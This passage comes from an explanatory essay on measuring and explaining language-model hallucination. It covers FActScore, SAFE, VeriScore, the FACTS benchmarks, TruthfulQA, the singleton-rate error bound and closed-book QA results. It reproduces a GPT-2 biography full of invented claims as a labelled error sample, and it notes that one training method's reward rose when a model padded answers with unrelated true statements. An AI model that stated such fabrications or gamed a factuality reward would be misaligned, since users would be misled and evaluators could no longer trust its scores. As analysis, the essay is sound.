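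Answers can also be wrongly marked correct. "Chernobyl" was marked correct for a nuclear plant that blew up in Russia, although Chernobyl is in Ukraine. Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right, but said in a footnote that he should have got three more.

Many newer tests have a language model compare the answer with a reference answer. This allows correct answers to be worded differently from the reference, but the score then depends on which model does the grading. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026) had a second model regrade answers to TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and up to a third of the grades changed.

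### Checking long text claim by claim

None of this helps much with a biography of 150 words that makes 35 claims, some true and some false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed checking each claim separately. They tested the method on biographies, which contain many specific facts and few opinions:

1. A model receives the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Min and colleagues used 183 people who have Wikipedia pages.
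2. Annotators split the text into atomic claims, each with one piece of information. "Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about her birthplace and one about her prizes.
3. Other annotators look for evidence on each claim in the English Wikipedia.
4. They label the claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt.
5. The score of the text is its factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported.

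The model's FActScore is the average over its texts:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

These scores depend on how irrelevant claims and refusals are counted. Irrelevant claims count against the model, and PerplexityAI made many because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without them, its score would be roughly 85%. The average leaves out prompts that a model declined to answer, so refusing to write about obscure people can raise a model's score.

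A claim labeled "not supported" isn't necessarily false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, they found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. In seven cases, the annotators had inferred an error from reading the whole page, often because it would have mentioned the fact if it were true. Five claims were subjective, three were mislabeled by the annotators, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong.

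Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version in which a language model checks each claim. A model given no evidence tends to accept the same plausible falsehoods that a reader would. When ChatGPT checked its own biographies without evidence, it estimated their precision at 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from human checking. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 65.1%.

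### LongFact, SAFE and the reward for saying more

A model can get a perfect FActScore by writing one safe sentence. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers, and SAFE, a program that checks the answers. SAFE splits a text into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense alone (such as by replacing "he" with a name), drops irrelevant ones, and has a language model judge the rest using Google search results.

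Their score, F1@K, combines precision with recall, which here means how close the text comes to a desired number of supported facts, K. With S supported claims out of T:

- precision P = S / T
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported

Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 80, of which 60 are supported. If full recall requires 64 supported claims (K = 64), the short answer has 100% precision but 16% recall, which gives it an F1 score of 27%. The long answer scores 83%, even though 20 of its claims are unsupported. With K = 10, the short answer scores 100% and the long one 86%.

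The results on LongFact show the same effect. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score fell to 66.4% when K was raised from 64 to 178.

No value of K in F1@K is right for every reader. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so adding a model whose answers contain many claims lowers the other models' scores. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could shift F1@K by more than ten percentage points for the same answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately, which seems clearer.

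Song and colleagues also criticized SAFE for splitting everything into claims, whether or not anyone could check them. Its output included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about whether Longwood House is a museum and how good a museum it is. Their checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred SAFE's list 26 times.

Three annotators checked 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so only one in sixteen of the unsupported claims in that sample was shown to be false.

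### A Civil War biography checked by hand

One of GPT-2's unselected samples shows how much the undecided claims matter. The largest model continued an article about American soldiers, which broke off as the army was trying a Corporal William Collins. GPT-2 finished the story of Collins in two sentences and went on to a Captain James J. Dall. The table covers the main claims, judged against the article and ordinary history books:

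| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collins's offence was desertion | Supported | The article says that he ran off for three years |
| His trial was in June | Unverifiable | |
| The court sentenced him to be shot | Unverifiable | |
| He stayed on active duty | Supported | The article mentions his promotion that June |
| Dall was born in Virginia in 1829 | Unverifiable | |
| That was "during the Revolution" | Contradicted | The Revolution ended in 1783 |
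| He joined the army in 1836 | Unverifiable | He would have been about seven |
| The 25th New York Volunteers had about 4,500 men in 1845 | Contradicted | The regiment dates from 1861 |
| One of his brothers was called James | Self-contradictory | James is his own name |
| He fought in the Mexican War | Unverifiable | |
| He served under a General John J. Sullivan | Unverifiable | |
| The Peninsula Campaign took place in 1863 | Contradicted | It took place in 1862 |
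| He was in charge of 54 heavy mortars | Unverifiable | |
| After serving as captain, he rose to second lieutenant | Self-contradictory | A second lieutenant ranks below a captain |

That makes two supported claims, three contradicted, two self-contradictory and seven unverifiable. The precision depends on what one does with the last group:

- Unverifiable claims count as unsupported: 2 / 14 = 14%
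- Unverifiable claims do not count at all: 2 / 7 = 29%

The two results differ by a factor of two, although the text and labels are the same. Counting every unverifiable claim as correct would give 9 / 14, or 64%. Dall's part of the text has no supported claims, so its precision is zero under both calculations in the list.

A checker that finds no record of Captain Dall can't tell whether GPT-2 made him up or he was a minor officer. Counting such unverifiable claims as unsupported penalizes true but obscure facts, but leaving them out would let a model fill pages with invented people without lowering its score.

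The self-contradictions are a particular problem for automatic checkers. Having a brother called James is not odd in itself, and a program that checked this claim alone would label it unverifiable. The same goes for a boy who joins the army at seven, since the dates of his birth and enlistment are separate claims. Splitting a text into atomic claims makes it possible to check them, but it discards the connections between them, where GPT-2 made some of its strangest mistakes.

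### How far automatic judges agree with people

People don't always agree on these labels either. When two freelancers labelled the same texts for FActScore, they agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported lower agreement. Two team members independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them. VeriScore matched their final joint verdict on 84% of the claims, so it was about as reliable as one more person.

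However, VeriScore's errors were mostly supported claims that it rejected. Among the claims on which both people agreed, it was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held for a text with half its claims accepted, the real precision would be about 66% rather than 50% (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.35). The ChatGPT judge in *FActScore* mostly made the opposite error, accepting unsupported claims. An automatic score may therefore be too high or too low, depending on the checker.

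The choice of evidence can affect the score even more than the choice of judge. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and against the person's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 percentage points and changed the ranking of the models. The first step, listing the claims in a text, is also unstable. Two runs of the program on the same text produced identical lists less than half the time.

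A model can also score well without being informative. Amatya and colleagues compared five ways of training a model to be more factual. The method with the highest precision on biographies produced replies of about one sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims each. Another method's training reward rose when the model added true statements unrelated to the question.

Checkers that work on biographies may fail on harder text. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested them in *DeepFact* on research reports that AI systems had compiled from many sources. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. The paper's proportions imply that about 59% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both. The two checkers tend to answer "unsupported" when a search snippet doesn't contain the evidence, and in research reports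 the evidence is often spread over a whole document. A checker that read full documents and asked follow-up questions reached 83.4%, or 87.2% with GPT-5 as its language model.

Huang and colleagues also hid claims with known answers among those they gave to specialists with PhD-level training. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% right. This low score is less alarming given that about four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, far more than a reader would expect. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. When the specialists instead reviewed the verdicts and reasons of successive AI checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

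Some apparent errors by automated fact-checkers are errors in the tests. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. One example depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" meant the same football club. After corrections, a small specialised checker called MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) attributes most failures to problems with the labels and warns against drawing strong conclusions from differences of less than five points.

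Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single percentage, because some of a checker's errors cancel out when it uses the same evidence for a small and a large model. But the size of the error can differ between models. The version of FActScore's judge that came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI. And if a larger model states more truths that are hard to find by searching, a checker that rejects whatever it can't find will understate the improvement.

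### Truth and faithfulness to a document

A summary can match its source document and still be false. If a newspaper article says that a 2018 crash happened in 2017, a summary that repeats the error is faithful to the article but factually wrong. A summary that gives the correct year is unfaithful because it contradicts the article.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four Google benchmarks that measure different kinds of factual accuracy. FACTS Grounding gives a model a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and tells it to use only the document. FACTS Parametric has the model answer 2,104 short questions from memory, without documents or search. FACTS Search lets the model look things up, and the fourth test uses images.

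Grounding is stricter than FActScore because one unsupported claim makes the whole response count as inaccurate. If each claim has a 98% chance of being faithful, independently of the others, a response with 30 claims passes 55% of the time. Vague responses also fail, such as Cheng and colleagues' example of a summary that mentions a company's "challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell.

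Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge the responses in Grounding. On 320 responses that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the people 76% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 72% of the time. People had accepted 79% of these responses, so a judge that accepted every response would have agreed with them more often, but it would have caught no errors. Differences of a few points in Grounding scores therefore mean little.

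Hacks/Hackers points out in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* that Google has a conflict of interest because it both runs the tests and competes in them. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the examples and left the rest with Kaggle, which tests the models but is owned by Google. However, part of the Search test uses questions that earlier Gemini models got wrong, which if anything would work against Google.

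These were some of the results in December 2025, as percentages of accurate responses:

| Model | Grounding (from a document) | Parametric (from memory) | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
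| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

The Parametric scores are a poor guide to how often these models are right in ordinary use, because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had all failed, and GPT-5 mini declined to answer two thirds of them. Comparing the columns is more useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro, was just as faithful to documents but answered far fewer of the Parametric questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered about as many correctly as GPT-5 but was faithful only half as often. A model can therefore improve at recalling facts without improving at summarising, so GPT-2's false biographies and false summaries need separate tests.

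By March 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Parametric with 78.9% and Search with 85.6%. Companies have released stronger models since then.

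## Why predicting text rewards plausible statements, including common falsehoods

Few of the tokens in a text carry facts, so most of what lowers a model's average loss has nothing to do with them. Take an invented passage of 200 tokens. Five carry facts, such as a surname or a year, and the other 195 carry grammar, style and subject. Compare two ways in which a model could get better at predicting it:

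- It raises the probability of the five fact-bearing tokens from 0.01 to 0.9. The average loss falls by 5 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) / 200 ≈ 0.11.
- It doubles the probability of the other 195, say from 0.2 to 0.4. The average loss falls by 195 × ln 2 / 200 ≈ 0.68.

The model therefore lowers its loss only about a sixth as much by going from near ignorance to near certainty about every fact in the passage as it does by improving moderately on everything else. Each fact-bearing token contributes more than each of the others (4.5, against 0.69), but there are few of them, and what the model learns from one seldom helps elsewhere. Knowing a person's year of birth, for example, helps only where that person comes up, whereas knowing English grammar helps in every passage.

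Even when the next token states a fact, much of the reward is for plausibility. Before training, GPT-2 gives each of its 50,257 tokens a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000. Suppose the next token is a year. If training narrows the prediction to about a hundred likely years, the correct year's probability rises to 0.01, which lowers the loss on that token by 6.2. Identifying the correct year, and so raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.9, lowers the loss by another 4.5. More than half of the improvement therefore comes before the model can identify the correct year. A model at that stage produces the wrong item of the right kind, as GPT-2 did with Ferdinand IX.

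This explains why models become fluent first, but it doesn't show that they never learn facts. Once a model has little left to gain from grammar and style, the 0.11 is most of the gain that remains, which is why Branwen expected larger models to achieve it eventually.

### How a spread of probability becomes a false date

Suppose a model has learned only that somebody was born in autumn. Its expected loss is lowest if it spreads its probability evenly over the 91 autumn dates, which gives ln 91, or about 4.5. If it put 0.9 on one of those dates without evidence for it, the expected loss would rise to about 6.7. Training therefore favours a spread that matches what the model has learned.

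But the program has to write something, so it draws one date. The sentence then gives "14 October" with no sign of uncertainty, though a date drawn this way is wrong 90 times out of 91. A person in the same position could write "in the autumn", but the training text has few examples of this because people usually leave out birthdays they don't know.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday. They asked three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

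Always taking the most probable date helps when one date is clearly more probable than the rest. If a model gives one date a probability of 0.3 and 70 others 0.01 each on many questions, and these probabilities are accurate, the most probable date is right 30% of the time. A date drawn at random from the same probabilities is right with a probability of 0.3² + 70 × 0.01², or just under 10%. So the sampling method alone can triple the number of correct dates. Always taking the top date can't do much for the person born in autumn, because that date is no more probable than the other 90 and the model would just give the same wrong answer every time.

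### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, turned this into a general result. They compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, which they call Is-It-Valid. A model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to tell them from false ones, so a model that would do badly at Is-It-Valid must also make errors when it writes.

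Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. Half of the items in the Is-It-Valid test are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test. Count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as "error" otherwise. The model can then fail in two ways:

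- It accepts a falsehood. It must then give that falsehood a probability of more than 1/|E|, and will sometimes write it.
- It rejects a true statement. Probability that belongs to the truth has then gone elsewhere. Little of it can be on the rejected true statements, which hold at most |V|/|E| between them, so most of it must be on falsehoods unless the model's probabilities are badly out of line with the training text.

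Adding these up gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 appears because each type of item makes up only half of the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their real share of the training text.

A stranger's birthday is a good check of the bound, since there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half of the test wrong. Its δ is zero because it accepts nothing. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

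### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts because no pattern predicts them. For such facts, they express the bound in terms of the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text divided by the total number of statements of such facts, including repeats. If a tiny training text has ten statements of birthdays, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure people, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

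They show that a model trained only to predict text should get at least about that share of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's estimator of how much a sample has missed. If you remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person. So about 20% of new statements should concern people who aren't in the training data, and the model can only guess their birthdays.

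Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training text, matter in the theorem because they indicate how many facts are missing from that text altogether. The theorem would hold even for a model that remembered every singleton perfectly.

The full statement has some corrections. With N training examples, and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, the following holds with 99% probability:

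error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, this gives:

| Training examples (N) | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | None |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

So "at least 20%" holds only for very large amounts of text. For small collections, the theorem guarantees nothing, though the reasoning behind it still gives reason to expect errors.

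### What the bound assumes, and what could change it

Kalai and colleagues make some assumptions that favor the model. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. They expect more errors where these assumptions fail. If the last one fails, the effect depends on whom users ask about, since users who asked only about Einstein would see very few mistakes.

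The bound depends more on calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ, the calibration error, should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training would make such a simple improvement. In OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies to models that have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. As proof that hallucination isn't inevitable, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a list of known answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. They argue that models still hallucinate after post-training largely because tests reward guessing.

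The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. The theorem covers any method of learning from the given text, so a trillion parameters would not help with a birthday that the text never mentions. More text would help if it included the missing birthdays, but it would also add new people who appear only once.

Other errors depend on the model. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers often used trigram models, which predict each word from only the two before it. Such a model can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only the words "out of" in each case. It must be wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much training text it has. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error. Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting errors in the same class. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many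 Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, while a related model that spelled the word out answered correctly.

### Objections and an experiment

The bound grew out of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and *Innovation* (2026) objects that their framework has no notion of truth beyond the training source. A fact is whatever can occur in the source, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it is true. The 2025 version largely meets this objection because one can define any set of statements as errors, but it still assumes that everything in the training text is valid.

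*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. The paper responds to a different argument, from computability theory, that some errors must remain on an infinite set of inputs. Its result is consistent with the one about the singleton rate, which would also approach zero with enough data. Neither result establishes whether that much data exists.

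Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship directly. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. When they changed how often facts repeated, raising the share seen once from 0% to 100%, the share of invented films rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts this increase, but its bound would give twice the rate for a calibrated model. The theory allows a lower rate when models are less well calibrated, as these were when more of their facts appeared once.

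They also deliberately made models miscalibrated. They trained T5-Small on invented biographies and, late in training, repeated 5% of them ten times. False statements fell by roughly 40% because the model became overconfident about facts it had learned and less often generated ones it hadn't. But the repetition also stopped its answers to direct questions from improving, while ordinary training kept making them slightly better.

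In two sizes of GPT-2, the same late repetition made hallucination worse, while repeating examples early in training reduced it by 8–10%. The bound doesn't explain why timing matters or why it has opposite effects in the two types of model, so something else is evidently involved. Miao and Kearns found that the exact numbers varied too much between models to treat the formula as an equation. I would rely on it for the direction of the effect, but not to forecast any model's error rate.

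### Falsehoods that many people repeat

All of this assumes that the training text has no mistakes, but WebText had many. When many people repeat the same falsehood, a model that predicts text better is more likely to repeat it too.

Take the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and suppose that 70% of the web pages on the question endorse it and 30% correctly say that nothing much happens. The numbers are invented:

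| Answer | Weak predictor | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| You may get arthritis | 20% | 70% |
| Nothing much happens | 10% | 30% |
| Something irrelevant | 70% | 0% |

The perfect predictor gives the right answer three times as often as the weak one, but it also states the myth more than three times as often. If the program always picks the most probable answer, the perfect predictor states the myth every time. Which model is more truthful depends on how we judge the irrelevant answers. The best-known test of this problem has the same difficulty.

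### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the training text. They distinguished these from errors that come from learning too little. For example, when they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643, a mistake that no popular belief explains. They expected larger models to make fewer errors of this kind but more imitative falsehoods.

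TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The researchers tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write another 380, which they didn't test. People then judged each model's answers. An answer counts as true if it avoids stating a falsehood, so a model that only said "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. For this reason, the judges also assessed whether each answer was informative.

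A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, reached 58% and 21%.

In all four families of models, the largest was less truthful than the smallest. The last column below divides the answers that were both true and informative by all informative answers:

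| Model | Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | True, among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 35.4% | 68.8% | 12.4% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 29.3% | 89.8% | 20.8% | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6B | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |
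| UnifiedQA | 60M | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% | 16% |
| UnifiedQA | 2.8B | 54.0% | 64.5% | 19.1% | 30% |

(GPT-Neo/J is an open imitation of GPT-3, and UnifiedQA is a version of T5 with extra training on questions.)

Larger models were less truthful, but the last column shows that this is mostly because small models gave less informative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Among informative answers, the share that were true stayed about level in GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J and rose in GPT-2 and UnifiedQA. The largest GPT-2 gave more false answers than the smallest, but also more answers that were both true and informative.

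Empty answers can't be the full explanation, though. The larger models again did worse in a multiple-choice version, where a model only has to give more probability to the true answers than to the false ones, and none did significantly better than guessing.

The questions might also have been unfair to the largest GPT-3, since Lin and colleagues used it to select more than half of them. But GPT-Neo/J, which was not used to select questions, showed the same decline, and rewording the questions made little difference. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family. The myths, rather than the style of the questions, seem to have caused the decline.

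### Later models

The finding is now mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, and scores rose again with size among the largest of these. But the newer models differed in more than size. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences and given WebGPT a browser, and DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily for quality. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers. Without that training, the Anthropic model's scores fell as its size increased, as they had with the older models.

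Improvement with size was slow at first. A straight line through InstructGPT's multiple-choice scores would have reached only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, hundreds of millions of times more than GPT-3 has. Lin and colleagues rightly distrusted this line, which rested on three points. In 2025 the test's creators published *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which introduced a version where each question has one true and one false answer. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was probably close to human level on it. By then, the most capable models also tended to be the most truthful.

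Post-training accounts for a good part of this. Among models at the same level on general tests of ability, those without it scored well below those with it. Changing the prompt had already shown that models could improve without new knowledge. The largest GPT-3 gave true answers 20% of the time with the standard prompt, 58% with the encouraging one and 12.5% with one that invited falsehoods. Much of the gain came from answers such as "I have no comment", but the share of informative answers that were true also rose, from 19% to 34%.

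*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the decline in truthfulness with model size seems to have ended even for models without post-training, though it leaves open whether this holds when models write their own answers. The paper does not establish why. Larger models may be better at recognising that a question like the one about knuckles is usually followed by a correction. Developers may also have chosen better training text, or that text may have included the test.

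That last possibility is hard to rule out, because the questions and answers have been on the web since 2021. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) lists evidence of such contamination among the test's faults. *HalluLens* also notes wrong and outdated answers in the answer key. Lin and colleagues had an outsider choose between a true and a false answer to 100 of the questions, and the outsider disagreed with the key on 7%. Errors of that size matter much more when models score above 90% than when they score 30%.

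In the new two-choice version, the wording of the answers also partly reveals which one is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and number of negations, and not the question. It distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful feature, which is partly to be expected in a test about myths, where the true answer is often "No". They also cite a small language model that reached 83% from the answers alone after training on that task. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of 790 and lowered their classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 models stayed much the same, so comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

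### What more parameters and more data change

More parameters reduce errors caused by poor prediction, such as the trigram model's pronoun mistakes, and help with facts that the training text contains. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. They found that references were more accurate when the model was larger and when more had been written on the topic.

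Only more data can help with arbitrary facts missing from the text, and it probably helps slowly. Smith and colleagues found that the number of works on a scholarly topic falls with the topic's rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.23. If mentions of birthdays followed the same curve, the singleton rate would be proportional to N raised to the power 1/1.23 − 1, or about −0.19. Ten times as much text would then lower a singleton rate of 20% to 13%, and a hundred times as much to about 8%. Birthdays may follow a different curve, but any distribution with a long tail of obscure people behaves roughly this way.

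Scale can make a model repeat common falsehoods more often. A small model may miss the myth about knuckles because it hasn't learned what people say about them, while a larger one picks it up. The 2021 results fit this, but later results show that the effect can be reversed, at least when developers also change the training text or add post-training. More text of the same kind doesn't help by itself. If 70% of the pages repeat the myth, collecting ten times as many similar pages won't change that share.

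## How facts are stored, and what larger models and more data add

Closed-book question answering, in which a model answers without documents or search, is the most direct test of which facts it stores in its parameters. The largest version of GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset correctly this way, and the smallest no more than 1.0%. Systems that looked up documents and took answers from them scored between 30% and 50%.

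Still, the largest GPT-2 gave 5.3 times as many correct answers as the smallest, with 13 times the parameters. Radford and colleagues concluded that too little capacity had been a major reason why neural networks did poorly on such questions. Andrews and Witteveen (2019), in *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model*, got 0.84% from the smallest GPT-2. When they put possibly relevant Wikipedia sentences in front of each question, the same model reached 4.45%, so part of what it lacked was the facts themselves. (They left out yes/no questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 4.1%.)

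### GPT-2's most confident answers

Of GPT-2's 30 most confident answers, the 22 that exact match accepted include Charles Darwin for *On the Origin of Species* and Tesco for the largest British supermarket chain. Most of the wrong answers are close to the subject:

| Question | GPT-2's answer | Its probability | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US state by land area | California | 59.2% | Alaska |
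| State on Montana's western border | Montana | 52.3% | Idaho |
| Actor who plays Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones* | Peter Dinklage | 52.1% | Liam Cunningham |
| Who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve | Janet Yellen | 51.5% | The US president |
| Most MVP awards in the NBA | Michael Jordan | 50.2% | Kareem Abdul-Jabbar |

Yellen had been the chair, Dinklage plays another character in the series, and Jordan won five of the awards while Abdul-Jabbar won six. Web pages about the Federal Reserve chair usually name the chair and rarely say who appoints them, so a model that has learned only which names go with which subjects will answer "Janet Yellen". GPT-2 made the same type of mistake when it invented Ferdinand IX in its history of Spain.

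GPT-2's probabilities were a useful guide to which answers to trust. It was right on 63.1% of the 1% of questions where it was most confident, and about 15% of all its correct answers came from that 1% (0.63 of the 4.1 percentage points of overall accuracy). It gave its 30 most confident answers an average probability of 59%, and 73% of them were marked right. This suggests that GPT-2 had stored a small number of facts fairly reliably, and that its answers to most other questions were little better than guesses.

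### Closed-book scores from GPT-3 onwards

OpenAI repeated the test in 2020 with GPT-3, which it trained in eight sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, is good evidence about the number of parameters because every size saw 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. These are the percentages correct when the prompt contained 64 questions with their answers as examples:

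| Parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| 350M | 4.5 | 16.3 |
| 760M | 7.9 | 26.5 |
| 1.3B | 9.7 | 32.1 |
| 2.7B | 13.2 | 42.3 |
| 6.7B | 17.0 | 51.6 |
| 13B | 21.0 | 57.5 |
| 175B | 29.9 | 71.2 |

Both scores rise at every step and show no sign of levelling off. But the largest model has 1,400 times the parameters of the smallest and still got seven in ten Natural Questions wrong. It did far better on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, probably because these tend to cover well-known facts. OpenAI suggested that Natural Questions depends on very fine detail from Wikipedia. A bug in OpenAI's filtering also left some test material in the training text, which may have helped the larger models most, since they memorise more.

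These scores understate what the models had stored. With no examples in the prompt, the 175B model scored 14.6% on Natural Questions, about half its score with examples, although its parameters were the same. Similarly, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that the largest of DeepMind's Gopher models tended to add extra information to its answers, so exact-match scoring rejected many correct ones.

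The choice of training text matters too. GPT-3's 1.3B version is slightly smaller than GPT-2, yet it answered more than twice as many of the questions. It was trained on far more text, including about 3.4 passes through the English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had removed from GPT-2's training data. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, is larger than GPT-3, but it scored 20.1% to GPT-3's 23.0% with one example in the prompt. DeepMind suspected this was because GPT-3's training mixture drew more heavily on Wikipedia. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that a Meta model with 13 billion parameters was competitive with GPT-3 on both tests.

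The table above therefore shows what more parameters do when the text stays the same. Comparisons between companies' models mix several causes.

### Names and dates in longer text

A short answer is easier to get right than a paragraph, in which the model chooses what to claim. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had five models continue a given text, as OpenAI had done to produce GPT-2's samples. The models were trained on the same data and ranged from 126 million to 530 billion parameters.

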